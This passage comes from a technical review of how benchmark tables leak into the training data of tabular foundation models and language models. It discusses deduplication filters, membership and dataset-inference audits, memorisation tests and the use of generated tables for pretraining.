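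A hash search is also likely to miss most of the overlap between a benchmark table and an artificially enlarged version of it, because the enlarged version's rows are newly generated. A person can recognize the connection from the names, though. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (2024) describes OpenML's "BNG(mv)" as an augmented version of the dataset "mv". The list of 43 real tables used to train Real-TabPFN-2.5 includes "BNG(breast-w)" and "BNG(tic-tac-toe)", enlarged versions of two small, widely used datasets. Anyone who tests the model on a suite that contains breast-w or tic-tac-toe, as OpenML-CC18 does, should count these as overlap.

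Reading can also produce false matches, because two tables from the same publisher may describe different things. It cannot find task-level overlap, such as the bus schedules that pair dates with weekdays, because nothing in their descriptions connects them with the benchmark.

#### Dataset versions

Differences between dataset versions cause missed matches at nearly every step of the search. Tschalzev and colleagues explain that a higher version number on OpenML means only that someone later uploaded a dataset under the same name. The new upload may be a correction, a preprocessed copy or something quite different. OpenML does not distinguish raw from preprocessed data and keeps little record of what an uploader changed. One popular benchmark uses preprocessed versions of several datasets, including seattlecrime6, although the originals were available.

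Each version has its own OpenML number, so a developer who excludes only the benchmark's number from a pre-training corpus may leave three other versions in it. If one of these stores the categories as codes or has lost a column, its row hashes will not match the benchmark's either.

The search should cover every version of each benchmark table, from OpenML and from the original source, because a copy in the corpus that no longer resembles the benchmark's version may be identical to another. It should also use the tables as downloaded, before the developer's own preprocessing. Garg and colleagues, for example, replaced categories with codes and merged the rarer classes of any target with more than ten classes. Hashes computed after those steps would miss copies that hashes of the downloaded tables would find.

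### The filters for Real-TabPFN and TabPFN-2.5

Garg and colleagues tested Real-TabPFN on 29 classification datasets from the AutoML Benchmark. To keep those datasets out of its training tables, they used a filter with five parts:

1. They considered only training tables with more than 10,000 rows, because every test table had fewer.
2. They compared dataset numbers, names and shapes.
3. They compared column names.
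4. They hashed rows and columns.
5. They read the metadata by hand to make sure that no training table shared a source with a test table, or was a subsample of that source.

They excluded any table that failed one of these checks, and ended up with 71 tables from OpenML and Kaggle.

Under the size rule, no training table can be an exact copy of a test table, whatever its name, headings or number formats, because the largest test table has only 9,873 rows. The rule still allows a larger table from which somebody drew a test table. Adult, for example, would have satisfied it even though ada, one of the 29 test tables, comes from Adult. Only the fifth part guards against this, and Adult is not on the list of 71.

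Garg and colleagues also tried two scraped collections, about 97,000 tables from Common Crawl and 658 from GitTables, and report running the same pipeline on both. The size rule cannot have applied there as stated, because the tables averaged only about 100 rows in Common Crawl and 1,000 in GitTables. Probably no one read the metadata of 97,000 tables either. Garg and colleagues say they chose a small curated set, without mixing in the scraped tables, to prevent contamination. The final model is therefore better protected than the models in that side experiment.

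#### Extending the filter to more benchmarks

For Real-TabPFN-2.5, Prior Labs extended the filter to TabArena, its own internal benchmarks and its validation collection. *TabPFN-2.5* describes filtering by dataset number, column structure, and row and column hashes, along with a manual reading of the metadata. It does not mention the size rule, which would no longer have worked because TabArena includes tables with up to 100,000 training rows.

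All 43 tables on the new list were already on the list of 71, so Prior Labs dropped 28. One of the dropped tables concerns employees' access rights at Amazon, and TabArena uses data from the same Kaggle competition. The company does not explain each removal, but the change shows why a filter has to be repeated for each new benchmark, because a table can pass the check against the AutoML Benchmark and still overlap with TabArena.

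Prior Labs removed three tables about bank marketing but kept a Kaggle table called "Term Deposit Prediction Data Set" on the new list. TabArena cites two papers on a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, and the data in those papers record whether each customer took out a term deposit. The names suggest that the tables share a source. The row hashes should have caught an unaltered copy, so either the tables are unrelated or someone changed the data. Only a comparison of the rows themselves would show which.

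TabArena cites release 17 of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, so the other two tables are from releases 14 and 16. Each release includes the earlier ones, so the tables may share some stars and galaxies, though perhaps very few, because each Kaggle table is only a small sample. The tables still describe the same kinds of object with the same kinds of measurement, so training on two of them prepares a model for the third. This counts as overlap even if no rows match, because the source is the same.

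The filter also protects only the benchmarks that Prior Labs checked. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of 94 biomedical prediction tasks, compares the sources of its data with the training data of several models pre-trained on real tables. It counts a match even if the preprocessing or the target differs. One task shares its source with Real-TabPFN-2.5's training data, one with TabDPT's, six with HyperFast's and eleven with iLTM's. In total, 15 of the 94 tasks match the training data of at least one of these models.

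### FlexTab's search of 300,000 tables

FlexTab's developers could not read the metadata of their whole corpus, so they relied on hashes and Armadillo. They evaluated the model on 158 tables from TabArena, TALENT-Tiny (a small selection from TALENT), and the text-heavy benchmarks CARTE and TextTab.

The row hashes flagged eight evaluation tables, four from TabArena and four from TALENT-Tiny. The developers call this a lower bound because their recipe did not normalise the cells and only matched tables with the same number of columns.

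They then embedded all the evaluation tables and up to 10,000 rows of each training table with Armadillo, and collected the ten most similar training tables for each evaluation table. The estimated overlaps were implausibly high, with a median of about 14% and at least one match above 50% for nearly every evaluation table. The developers inspected the pairs and found that many were unrelated. They attribute the false matches to TabArena's many numeric tables, because any two large tables of numbers are likely to share many cell values.

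They gave Armadillo's three best candidates for each evaluation table, up to 474 pairs, to an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, and asked it to judge whether each pair was a real match. They then checked by hand every pair the agent accepted and confirmed 48. About nine in ten candidates were therefore either false matches or real matches that the agent wrongly rejected.

| Benchmark | Flagged by row hashes | Confirmed by either method |
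|---|---|---|
| TabArena | 4 | 15 |
| TALENT-Tiny | 4 | 6 |
| CARTE | 0 | 2 |
| TextTab | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 25 |

In nine of the 48 pairs, the training table lacked the benchmark's target column. Two evaluation tables, one from CARTE and one from TALENT-Tiny, had only confirmed matches of this kind. The other 23 each had at least one match that included the labels.

The row hashes alone had found only a third of the known overlap. Fifteen tables are 29% of TabArena. Even the figure of 25 is probably too low, because nobody checked the pairs that the agent rejected or the candidates ranked fourth to tenth. Limiting the training tables to 10,000 rows also makes it hard to find a small benchmark table inside a very large one, since a sample of 1% of the training table's rows will contain only about 1% of the benchmark's rows.

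#### What the developers did with the matches

FlexTab's developers did not retrain the model without the 25 tables. They argued that the overlap had little effect, because training used each table only a few times, with random rows and a random target, and the model is fairly small. They also noted that FlexTab did best on CARTE, where they had found two matches, and less well on TabArena, where they had found 15. That comparison is weak evidence about memorization, since CARTE contains a lot of text, which FlexTab was designed to handle.

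Better evidence on whether overlap gave FlexTab a general advantage comes from a comparison with TabPFNv2.6, which trained only on generated tables. The comparison covers the 87 tables in TabArena and TALENT-Tiny, where text plays a smaller part. Of these, 21 have matches in FlexTab's training corpus. FlexTab's median score was 0.2% below TabPFNv2.6's on the tables without matches and 0.3% below on the tables with them. If overlap had given FlexTab a general advantage, the gap should have narrowed on the tables with matches. Two tests sensitive to the middle of the distribution found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.21 and p = 0.24).

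The claim that training used each table only a few times is doubtful. The developers report about 30 million training steps and a batch size of one table. If each step used one table, the average table was used about 100 times. For a table with 20 columns, the model would have had to predict the benchmark's target in roughly five of those passes. This is still less exposure than it took to raise test scores in the experiments with language models, so the conclusion may be right despite the weak argument for it.

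A third test, which gives more weight to the extremes, did find a difference between the two groups. The medians would look the same if FlexTab had memorised three or four of the 21 tables and gained nothing on the rest. The developers could test this by checking whether the corpus copies of the tables with the largest gains included the labels. They could also rerun the comparison without the tables whose only matching copies lacked the labels, since a model cannot have learned the answers from those copies.

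## Testing a model whose training data cannot be searched

When developers publish neither the training data nor a list of its contents, an evaluator can send tables to the model and look for behaviour that only earlier exposure would explain. The oldest of these tests examine one row at a time. In a membership inference attack, the tester measures the model's loss on a row and treats an unusually low loss as a sign that the row was in the training data.

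### Why the loss on single rows is a weak sign

A model's loss on a row depends mostly on how hard the row is to predict, so a low loss is weak evidence that the model was trained on that row. Almost any model will be confident and correct about a loan applicant with a secure job, large savings and a small loan. The test is even harder for tabular foundation models because their loss depends mainly on the labelled rows in the input. Developers also often vary the target during pre-training, so a model may seldom have had to predict the benchmark's own label.

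Averaging a model's loss over a whole dataset is a weak test of whether the dataset was in its training corpus. Wahdany and colleagues did this for tables inside and outside the corpus of SAP-RPT-1-OSS and could not clearly separate the two groups. For TabDPT, the average loss gave an AUC of 0.61. The AUC here is the chance that the test ranks a random dataset from the corpus above a random dataset from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

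Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, tried to remove the influence of the labelled rows. For each row under test, they built a context from copies of that same row, one for each possible label. This context gives no clue to the right label, so any preference the model shows for that label must come from its weights. They averaged the result over 48 variations of the context and subtracted the same model's result from before fine-tuning, which cancels out much of the effect of the row's difficulty.

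They fine-tuned ConTextTab, the SAP model from the paper that Wahdany and colleagues cite for SAP-RPT-1-OSS, on one task at a time. They kept the labelled rows and queries the same for up to 500 passes, which makes memorisation easy. They detected memorisation in eight of ten tasks, with an AUC of at most 0.67. A memorisation signal appeared in 12% of runs with 50 query rows per training step, but in only 1.8% with 512. When they trained on several tasks together and drew the rows at random, the number of tasks with a signal fell from five to one. That signal appeared only at the tenth pass, and they estimate that realistic training takes two to five passes.

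These figures may still be too high. After discarding runs in which fine-tuning had distorted the model, Capano and Böhler counted any AUC above 0.5 as a detection, and with 1,128 runs some of those detections will be due to chance. On one task the AUC was 0.66, but at a threshold that flagged 10% of non-members, the probe found only 2% of members, fewer than random flagging would find.

Some published attacks on tabular in-context learning look far stronger because they test whether a row was among the labelled rows in the input, rather than in the training data. *TabPATE* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.96 on this test, but an evaluator supplies those rows and so already knows the answer.

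### Fingerprinting a whole dataset

Dataset inference tests a whole table at once, so it can combine many traces that are too faint to use separately. Wahdany and colleagues developed the first version for tabular foundation models. Their method needs only the model's predicted probabilities, so it works on a hosted service.

The auditor first splits a table with known labels into labelled rows and test rows. The auditor then applies one of 20 manipulations to the input, such as adding noise to the columns, shuffling the rows or making a different column the target. From the model's output, the auditor calculates one of 14 signals, such as the accuracy, the loss or the difference between the two highest class probabilities. Finally, the auditor repeats the manipulation at different settings and uses one of 11 reductions, such as the mean, range or slope, to condense the resulting series of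 signal values into one number.

Multiplying the three gives 3,080 combinations, but many make no sense. A slope, for example, needs settings with a natural order, such as the amount of noise, and random shuffles have no order. The researchers use 678 combinations, which give each dataset a fingerprint of 678 numbers.

Two of the manipulations show the idea most clearly. The first gives the model only the test rows, without the labelled rows. The model can then do little but guess unless it trained on the table, in which case it may still get some labels right. The second copies test rows into the labelled rows with wrong labels. A model that relies on its input will repeat the wrong labels, but one that has memorised the table may not.

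Suppose, in an invented example, that an auditor copies a growing share of credit-g's test rows with wrong labels, and the loss rises steadily from 0.5 with none copied to 0.7 with all copied, a slope of 0.2. For a similar table outside the corpus, the loss might rise from 0.5 to 1.3, a slope of 0.8. The slope is one of the 678 features, and on its own it would prove little, since a table with very regular labels might resist corruption for other reasons.

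The most useful features differ from one model to another. For SAP-RPT-1-OSS, nine of the ten most influential features came from changing the target column or from replacing the labelled rows with the nearest neighbours of each test row. None of TabDPT's top ten came from either. Therefore, an auditor can't replace the 678 features with a short list that worked on a different model.

### The external audit

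A data owner or evaluator usually knows of some tables that cannot be in a model's training data, such as unpublished ones, but doesn't know of any that certainly are. The external audit therefore treats the problem as a search for outliers. The auditor computes fingerprints for the tables known to be absent and fits an Isolation Forest to them. This method repeatedly splits the fingerprints at random values of random features. Unusual fingerprints are isolated after fewer splits than typical ones, so the number of splits gives a score for how unusual a fingerprint is.

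The auditor then scores the suspect dataset and converts the score into a conformal p-value, which depends only on its rank among the known non-members:

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of known non-members and k is the number of them that score at least as high as the suspect. With 19 known non-members, a suspect that scores higher than all of them gets p = 1/20 = 0.05. No suspect can get a lower value, however strange its fingerprint. If two of the 19 score at least as high, p = 3/20 = 0.15. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 known non-members.

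The p-value is valid only if a suspected table that was not in the training data would resemble the known non-members. A table of share prices may look unusual to an auditor who compares it with 19 hospital tables simply because its subject is different. Generated tables can also serve as known non-members and are easy to make in the thousands, but they may differ from real tables in many ways.

Two steps in the procedure could make p-values too small. It keeps only the features on which the suspects differ clearly from the known datasets, and it appears to score the known datasets with the same forest it fitted to them. In the test on SAP-RPT-1-OSS, however, the p-values of non-members were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

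### The internal audit and the blind baseline

Developers know which datasets were in their own model's training corpus, and outsiders know too if the developers have published a list. An auditor with this information can train a classifier to distinguish the fingerprints of datasets in the corpus (members) from those of datasets outside it. Wahdany and colleagues tried logistic regression, XGBoost and TabPFN-2.5 as the classifier. They left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and predicted whether the one left out was a member.

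A classifier can separate members from non-members without detecting any memory of the training data, because the two groups may contain different kinds of tables. SAP-RPT-1-OSS is an extreme case. Its developers dropped all tables with 150 rows or fewer from T4. Wahdany and colleagues used such tables as the non-members, so every member had more rows than every non-member. They removed features that measure size directly, but a table's size also affects how accurate and confident a model's predictions are.

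To measure this effect, they ran the same audit on a blind baseline, a model that had trained on neither group. They used TabPFN-2.5, which had trained only on freshly generated tables. Any success the audit has on this baseline must come from differences between the tables, so only success beyond that level counts as evidence of memory.

These are the AUCs with TabPFN-2.5 as the classifier in the internal audit:

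| Audited model | Internal audit | Its blind baseline | External audit | Its blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| TabDPT | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Without the blind baseline, an auditor could have wrongly concluded from the 0.69 in the first row that TabPFN-2.5 was trained on T4.

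The internal result for SAP-RPT-1-OSS is the strongest evidence so far that a tabular foundation model can retain recognisable traces of individual datasets. Wahdany and colleagues give a maximum of 0.997 in their ICML abstract. But the blind baseline may not remove the whole effect of table size. A model trained only on tables with more than 150 rows may behave oddly on smaller ones even if it has seen none of the audited tables, and TabPFN-2.5 may not behave the same way. Developers of a new model could avoid this problem by holding back a random sample of the larger tables before training.

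The result for TabDPT is much weaker. The excess was 0.084, with a standard error of 0.034, and it depended on the classifier. With logistic regression, the blind baseline did slightly better than the audit of TabDPT. The non-members came from two benchmark suites, so they too may have differed from the members. Three of the study's six researchers work at Layer 6 AI, which developed TabDPT, but the code is public, so others can repeat the audit.

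The external audit is usually too weak to determine whether a particular dataset was in the training data. Its AUC of 0.65 means that a random member looks more unusual than a random non-member about 65% of the time. But some members of the SAP corpus got the smallest possible p-value, so the audit can occasionally produce strong evidence about a single table.

### What makes a dataset detectable

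To find out why an audit can detect the training data of some models, Wahdany and colleagues retrained nanoTabPFN, a small teaching version of TabPFN, under different conditions. When they trained it on a fixed set of generated tables, the audit detected almost nothing. When they trained it on real tables from T4, the AUC rose to 0.92. They report no blind baseline for this experiment, so differences between members and non-members may account for part of that AUC.

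They also trained a version on imitations of the real tables. For each table they fitted a Gaussian copula, a model that reproduces the distribution of values in each column and the correlations between pairs of columns, and drew new rows from it. The AUC was 0.90, nearly as high as with the real tables. The detectable trace can therefore come from a table's overall statistics, without memory of real rows. This matters for overlap because two samples from the same source may have very similar statistics. However, the researchers seem to have audited the imitations, so it is unclear whether an audit of the original table would detect that a model had trained on its imitation.

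Repetition had an effect only in extreme cases. The researchers reduced the number of generated tables while keeping the amount of training constant. By their settings, each run drew about 100,000 tables (80 epochs of 25 steps, with 50 tables per step). With 50,000 different tables, each appeared about twice and the AUC was 0.50. With 500 tables, each appeared about 200 times and the AUC was 0.56. With 100 tables, each appeared about 1,000 times and the AUC was 0.72.

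Increasing nanoTabPFN from 3.7 million to 115.8 million parameters left the AUC at 0.50 in their experiment. But they varied the size only with the 50,000 generated tables, where they had detected no memorisation even with the small model. A larger model might still memorise more of a corpus of real tables, as larger language models appear to do.

### Why a blank result does not clear a model

A negative audit result is weak evidence that a table was not in the training data. In the experiment with 500 generated tables, the researchers knew that the model had trained on each table about 200 times, yet the audit barely beat guessing. An outsider with the same result might have concluded that the tables were not in the corpus.

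The audit also had little data for Real-TabPFN-2.5. It compared only 20 known training datasets, the OpenML part of the published training list, with the 51 datasets in TabArena. The standard error of the AUC was 0.08, so the audit could easily have missed a modest signal. Wahdany and colleagues think it more likely that the model retained little, because its fine-tuning penalised large changes to the weights. Both explanations fit the data. Wahdany and colleagues also note that their method ignores the details of each model's architecture and training, and that a test designed for one model might find more.

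A positive result shows only that a model behaves differently on the tested table than on unseen tables. This can happen even if the model has learned nothing about the benchmark's labels. To estimate any gain in accuracy from exposure to the benchmark, an evaluator needs another experiment, such as a comparison on a fresh sample from the same source.

### Memorisation tests on language models

A tabular foundation model can only return predictions for the labels in its input, but a language model can write out whole rows. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, used this for four tests of whether a model has memorised a table in its usual CSV form, a text file with one row per line:

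| Test | What the model receives | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The first rows of the file | The next rows, exactly |
| Row completion | Consecutive rows from a random place | The next row, exactly |
| Feature completion | A row with one highly distinctive value missing | That value |
| First token | Consecutive rows from a random place | The first token of the next row |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were current at the time, were tested on six popular tables and on five that had not been freely available online before 2022. Both models reproduced the opening rows of all six popular tables. There was also evidence that they had memorized rows from the middle of Titanic, Diabetes, Wine and Iris, and GPT-4 could write out Iris and Wine in full. There was no such evidence for Adult or a table of Californian house prices. The tests found no sign of memorization for the five newer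 tables.

The researchers also measured how much this knowledge helped by changing digits that did not matter for the prediction and disguising names and other identifiers. On Titanic, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 96% to 82%, compared with 79% for logistic regression. On Adult, GPT-4's accuracy stayed at 81%. Noise and other reformatting lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points across the memorised tables but made no clear difference on the newer ones. GPT-4 had beaten logistic regression on three of five memorised tables in their original form and on none of the newer tables.

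The contrast was even sharper for share prices. GPT-4 predicted the next day's value of the NASDAQ index from the previous 20 days with a typical error of 0.07% for 2020, before its training data ended, and 1.30% for 2022. Repeating the previous day's value gave an error of 1.20% for 2022.

Success on one of the four tests is strong evidence that a model has memorised a table, because it can't guess a long row of random measurements. Bordt and colleagues warn that a failure means little, since a model may have memorised a table without reproducing it on request. Later results support this warning. Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen developed tests for a wider range of language models, and *When Large Language Models Know the Table* includes a rerun of the four tests on six newer models. None of the six completed a single row of Adult in 250 attempts. On Iris, Qwen-32B completed 182 rows and Llama-8B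 only 5.

This lack of sensitivity is a practical problem because researchers keep using these tables. Gorla and Puduppully cite a survey of language models for tables that recommends nine benchmark datasets, including Adult, the Pima diabetes table and Heart Disease.

#### Multiple-choice questions

*When Large Language Models Know the Table* tests models on recognizing a table's contents instead of reciting them. In a completion question, the researchers hide about a fifth of a row's columns, never the target, and ask the model to choose the right values from five options. In an existence question, they show five complete rows and ask which one is in the dataset. They wrote 200 questions of each type per table, mostly about unusual rows, which are harder to guess.

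The researchers also asked the same questions about three altered versions of each table. One fills each column with random draws from that column's values, which destroys the connections within rows. Another swaps the values within each column. The last replaces column names and categories with codes. They compared each model with random guessing and with two baselines that use how often each value occurs in its column. For this they used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that either the model or the baseline got right, but not both. If a model beats random guessing on the original table at the 1% significance level, they call the dataset contaminated for that model.

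The test detected contamination in four of eight public tables: Adult and Titanic for all six models in the registry, a table of credit-card clients for five, and Iris for four. Completion accuracy on Adult ranged from 44% for Mistral-7B to 72% for Llama-70B, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell to between 15% and 23% on the version of Adult with exchanged values. Larger models generally had stronger signals. The test detected no contamination in the blood, diabetes, gamma and mushroom tables, or in a generated control table. These figures come from a revised version of the paper.

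Beating random guessing is weak evidence that a model has seen the dataset, however. One sample question about Adult describes a married man with a professional degree who works 67 hours a week. The right answer is that he is a 39-year-old professional. The wrong answers are that he is an 82-year-old clerk or a farm worker aged 37, 62 or 84. Anyone could answer this without having seen Adult. In the paper's detailed results, none of the six models did significantly better on Adult than the baselines that use column frequencies.

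The credit-card table raises a similar doubt. All six models beat guessing on the version with coded names, and Llama-70B did better there (68%) than on the version with real names (39%). The table lists bills for six successive months, so a model can often work out a missing bill from the others. Titanic is a more convincing case because accuracy fell sharply on the coded version, and the researchers report that frequencies alone could not explain the scores.

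The outcome also depends on how many columns the researchers hide in the questions. When they hid half, several detections disappeared from the completion test and some new ones appeared in the existence test. They did not estimate how much the models' knowledge would raise a benchmark score.

#### Leaving out a class

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested directly for prior knowledge of the labels. They removed every row of one class from the labelled examples, then asked the model to classify those rows. A method that learns only from the examples cannot predict the missing class, so it scores zero, as all eight conventional methods in the study did. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the missing labels of Iris and a breast cancer table almost perfectly, and many of those of Wine and a bank table. After this and other checks, Garnelo and Czarnecki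 kept 11 of their 19 datasets for the main analysis.

The study weakened its test by coding the classes as whole numbers. A language model might have guessed the missing number because the test rows looked unlike the examples. An evaluator could check for this by running the same test on a private table, where a correct answer can only be a guess. The test does not work on tabular foundation models because they cannot predict a label that is missing from their input.

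#### Loss-based tests on language models

If an evaluator can see the probability that a language model gives each token, the loss becomes useful again. *Tab-MIA* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four open models on half of the tables in each of several collections and tried to tell that half from the rest. After three passes over the training tables, the best AUC was 0.98 on short Wikipedia tables but only 0.72 on 20-row pieces of Adult. The loss may be more informative here because a language model has to predict every cell of a table during training, whereas a tabular foundation model only has to predict the target. However, three passes over a small collection expose a model to each table far more intensively than ordinary pre-training usually does.

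### Letting the model continue past its answer

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four base models, which are language models that continue a text and have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples, usually five, followed by a question from a benchmark's test set, and switched off the settings that normally stop the output after the answer. A base model then continues with more questions in the same format. If it has memorised the test set, some of these will be real test questions that were not in its input.

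A test question counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, any options and the reference answer. Capitals and spacing could differ, but the wording had to match. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base showed by far the most leakage. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It even repeated a spelling mistake from one HumanEval problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K.

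All four models appeared to reproduce 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, including two with few matches on other benchmarks. WinoGrande's questions come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one question can write the other without having seen it before. Match rates therefore need to be compared across models. Like a blind baseline, the similar rate across these four indicates how many matches to expect without prior exposure.

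The researchers also recalculated each model's score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell from 78.0 to 76.5. This adjustment overestimates the unearned gain, since a model could have solved some leaked questions anyway. For example, it gives ERNIE 4% on HumanEval, which can't be its real ability.

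The published figures allow a better estimate, by separating ERNIE's accuracy on leaked questions from its accuracy on the others:

| Benchmark | All questions | Leaked questions | Other questions | After marking leaked questions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 59% | 76% | 50% | 33% |
| GSM8K | 91% | 92% | 87% | 17% |
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 99% | 97% | 14% |

ERNIE scored 50% on the GPQA-Main questions it failed to write out, close to the other three models' scores on the whole benchmark (48% to 51%). If the questions it did write out are equally hard, leakage added about 9 points to its score, much less than the 26 points that the adjustment subtracts. On OpenBookQA, this method gives a gain of at most a point or two, because the questions are easy for all the models. These estimates are too low if ERNIE had also seen questions that it failed to write out.

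Qin and colleagues stress that finding no matches doesn't prove that a training corpus was clean. The strict rule can also miss obvious cases of contamination. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval with different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 99% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6% with the matching solution.

All 20 benchmarks consist of text, but the method should carry over to tables. An evaluator could prompt a base model with ten consecutive rows of a benchmark table and compare its output with the rest of the file. Chance matches would be more common than with text. Each row of Iris has four measurements with one decimal place, so a model that has learned the typical measurements of irises will sometimes produce a real row. The evaluator should count matches only in columns with many possible values, or compare the count with that of a model known not to have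 been trained on the table.

### Matching the test to the access

| What the evaluator can use | Suitable test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions from a tabular model, and tables it cannot have seen | External audit (Wahdany and colleagues) | Often too weak for a verdict on one table |
| The same, and some of the model's training list | Internal audit (Wahdany and colleagues) | Needs a blind baseline and enough members |
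| A tabular model before and after fine-tuning | Contradictory copies of a row (Capano and Böhler) | Little signal after realistic training |
| A language model through a chat interface | Missing class (Garnelo and Czarnecki), row completion (Bordt and colleagues) or multiple choice (*When Large Language Models Know the Table*) | Failure means little, and general knowledge can look like memory |
| Token probabilities from a language model | Loss on whole tables (German and colleagues) | Needs similar tables that the model has not seen |
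| Free text completion from a base model | Continuation past the answer (Qin and colleagues) | Finds only what the model writes out exactly |

For a classification benchmark, the missing-class test is the best first test of a chat model because it bears directly on the labels and needs few queries. Row completion can then provide stronger evidence for suspicious tables.

If a hosted tabular model has no published training list, an evaluator can only use the external audit. Auditing all 51 TabArena datasets at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average, even if the model had seen none of them. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the evaluator could require a p-value of 0.05/51 for each dataset, but the formula can't produce a value that small without at least 1,019 known non-members. Few evaluators have that many private tables. They would have to generate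 most of them, then use a blind baseline to check that the audit was not just separating real tables from generated ones.

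## Pre-training on generated tables and tuning against the benchmark

An evaluator doesn't need to search for benchmark tables in a model's training data if the developers trained it only on generated tables. Several of the strongest models were trained this way. According to *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), the model family at the top of the October leaderboard learned entirely from generated tables, and its largest version ranks first on eight benchmarks. NVIDIA has released the generator and the training code. But results can still be biased, because developers may have used benchmark scores to design the generator or choose which version to release.

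### How a generator makes a table

Most synthetic priors build tables from structural causal models, which are sets of variables in which each variable depends on some of the others and on random noise. The generator described in Prior Labs' TabPFN-3 report first picks a random table size. It then draws a graph without loops, in which nodes stand for variables and arrows for influences. Nodes without incoming arrows get random values. The generator calculates the other nodes in order, each from the nodes that point to it, using a randomly chosen formula and some noise. It then picks some nodes as features and one as the target, and finally makes some adjustments to the table.

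In an invented example, the graph has four nodes. A and B are random, C = 2A − B + noise, and D = B × C + noise. The target is "yes" if D is above zero.

| A | B | Noise in C | C | Noise in D | D | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 | −1.80 | no |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | yes |
| −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −1.5 | 0.2 | −1.00 | no |
| −0.9 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.14 | yes |

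The model receives only B, C and the target, and has to infer from the labelled rows that the target is usually "yes" when B and C have the same sign. Remembering this rule doesn't help with the next table, which has a different graph and different formulas. The model can only improve by getting better at inferring rules from labelled rows.

Other generators work differently. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2025) uses a neural network with random weights as the graph and takes the values of some of its nodes as columns. *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* (Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) compares several generators, including TabForestPFN's, which fits decision trees and other standard methods to random data and uses their predictions as labels.

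### What generated tables rule out

These generators use no real tables, so their output can contain a benchmark's rows only by coincidence. The chance that 1,000 random yes-or-no labels all match the 1,000 labels of credit-g is about 1 in 10^301. Garg and colleagues say TabPFNv2 was pre-trained on more than 100 million generated tables, but even with that many the chance of a match remains negligible.

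The same reasoning applies when researchers test forecasts on past events. If a researcher tests a model on companies' 2015 earnings, but the model's pre-training data run to 2025, a good score might reflect what the model learned about those companies from later data, an error known as look-ahead bias. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) describes this problem for RoBERTa and Llama-2, two language models that convert news articles into numbers for predictions. Both learned from text published after much of the news in the study, so the study repeats its analysis with a version of ChronoGPT whose training text ends in December 1999, before the news sample begins. A tabular model trained only on generated tables needs no such substitute, because its weights contain no information about any company.

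This argument covers only what the weights have learned. The input can still contain information from the future, such as a statistic published weeks after the supposed forecast date. In *Forecasting Food Inflation in Real Time with Tabular Foundation Models*, Linsky used TabPFN to forecast American food prices and still applied strict time-based splits and rules for publication delays. From December 2023 to December 2025, TabPFN's forecasts had an R² of 0.69, while every other method had a negative R², which is worse than predicting the average. If the weights came from generated tables alone, memory of those months cannot explain the result. But 25 monthly values of one series are little evidence that TabPFN would do as well on other series.

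Text columns can also reintroduce look-ahead bias. If a language model has converted a column of news headlines into numbers, those numbers may reflect later events, regardless of how the tabular model was trained.

The argument also applies only to particular weights. It does not cover Real-TabPFN-2.5, for instance, which also learned from real tables. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) gives the TabPFN software version used for each analysis, which helps readers identify which weights made the predictions. Some generators also imitate specific real tables, and the audits of nanoTabPFN show that such imitations can leave traces in a model.

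Outsiders cannot always check that a model's training tables were generated. According to *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026), Google reports that its model TabFM learned from synthetic tables but has not released the generator or the training code. Users have to trust Google's report, whereas anyone can run Kumo Tabular's generator.

### Why developers still use real tables

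Real tables may contain patterns that no current generator produces. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) gives this as the common reason for adding real tables to pre-training, and argues that a model will predict loan defaults well only if its training data resemble real loan data. Because real tables bring back the risk of overlap between training and benchmark data, the review also checks its own benchmark datasets against the published training lists of Real-TabPFN and TabDPT.

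Garg and colleagues measured the gain directly by continuing the training of TabPFNv2 on 71 real tables from OpenML and Kaggle, after the filtering described earlier. They trained for 20,000 steps on one table per step, so each table was used about 280 times. On 29 test datasets, the mean normalised ROC AUC rose from 0.954 to 0.976. On this scale, the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If the best and worst methods on a dataset had AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80, a gain of 0.022 would equal 0.0022 in ordinary AUC.

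The choice of real tables mattered more than their number. The OpenML tables alone raised the score by 0.019 and the Kaggle tables alone by 0.015. Tables scraped from GitTables also helped, but less than these curated ones. The far larger set from Common Crawl made the model worse than the original, even though Garg and colleagues had first removed the noisy tables. They attribute this mainly to the Common Crawl tables being small, whereas the curated ones mostly had 10,000 to 100,000 rows.

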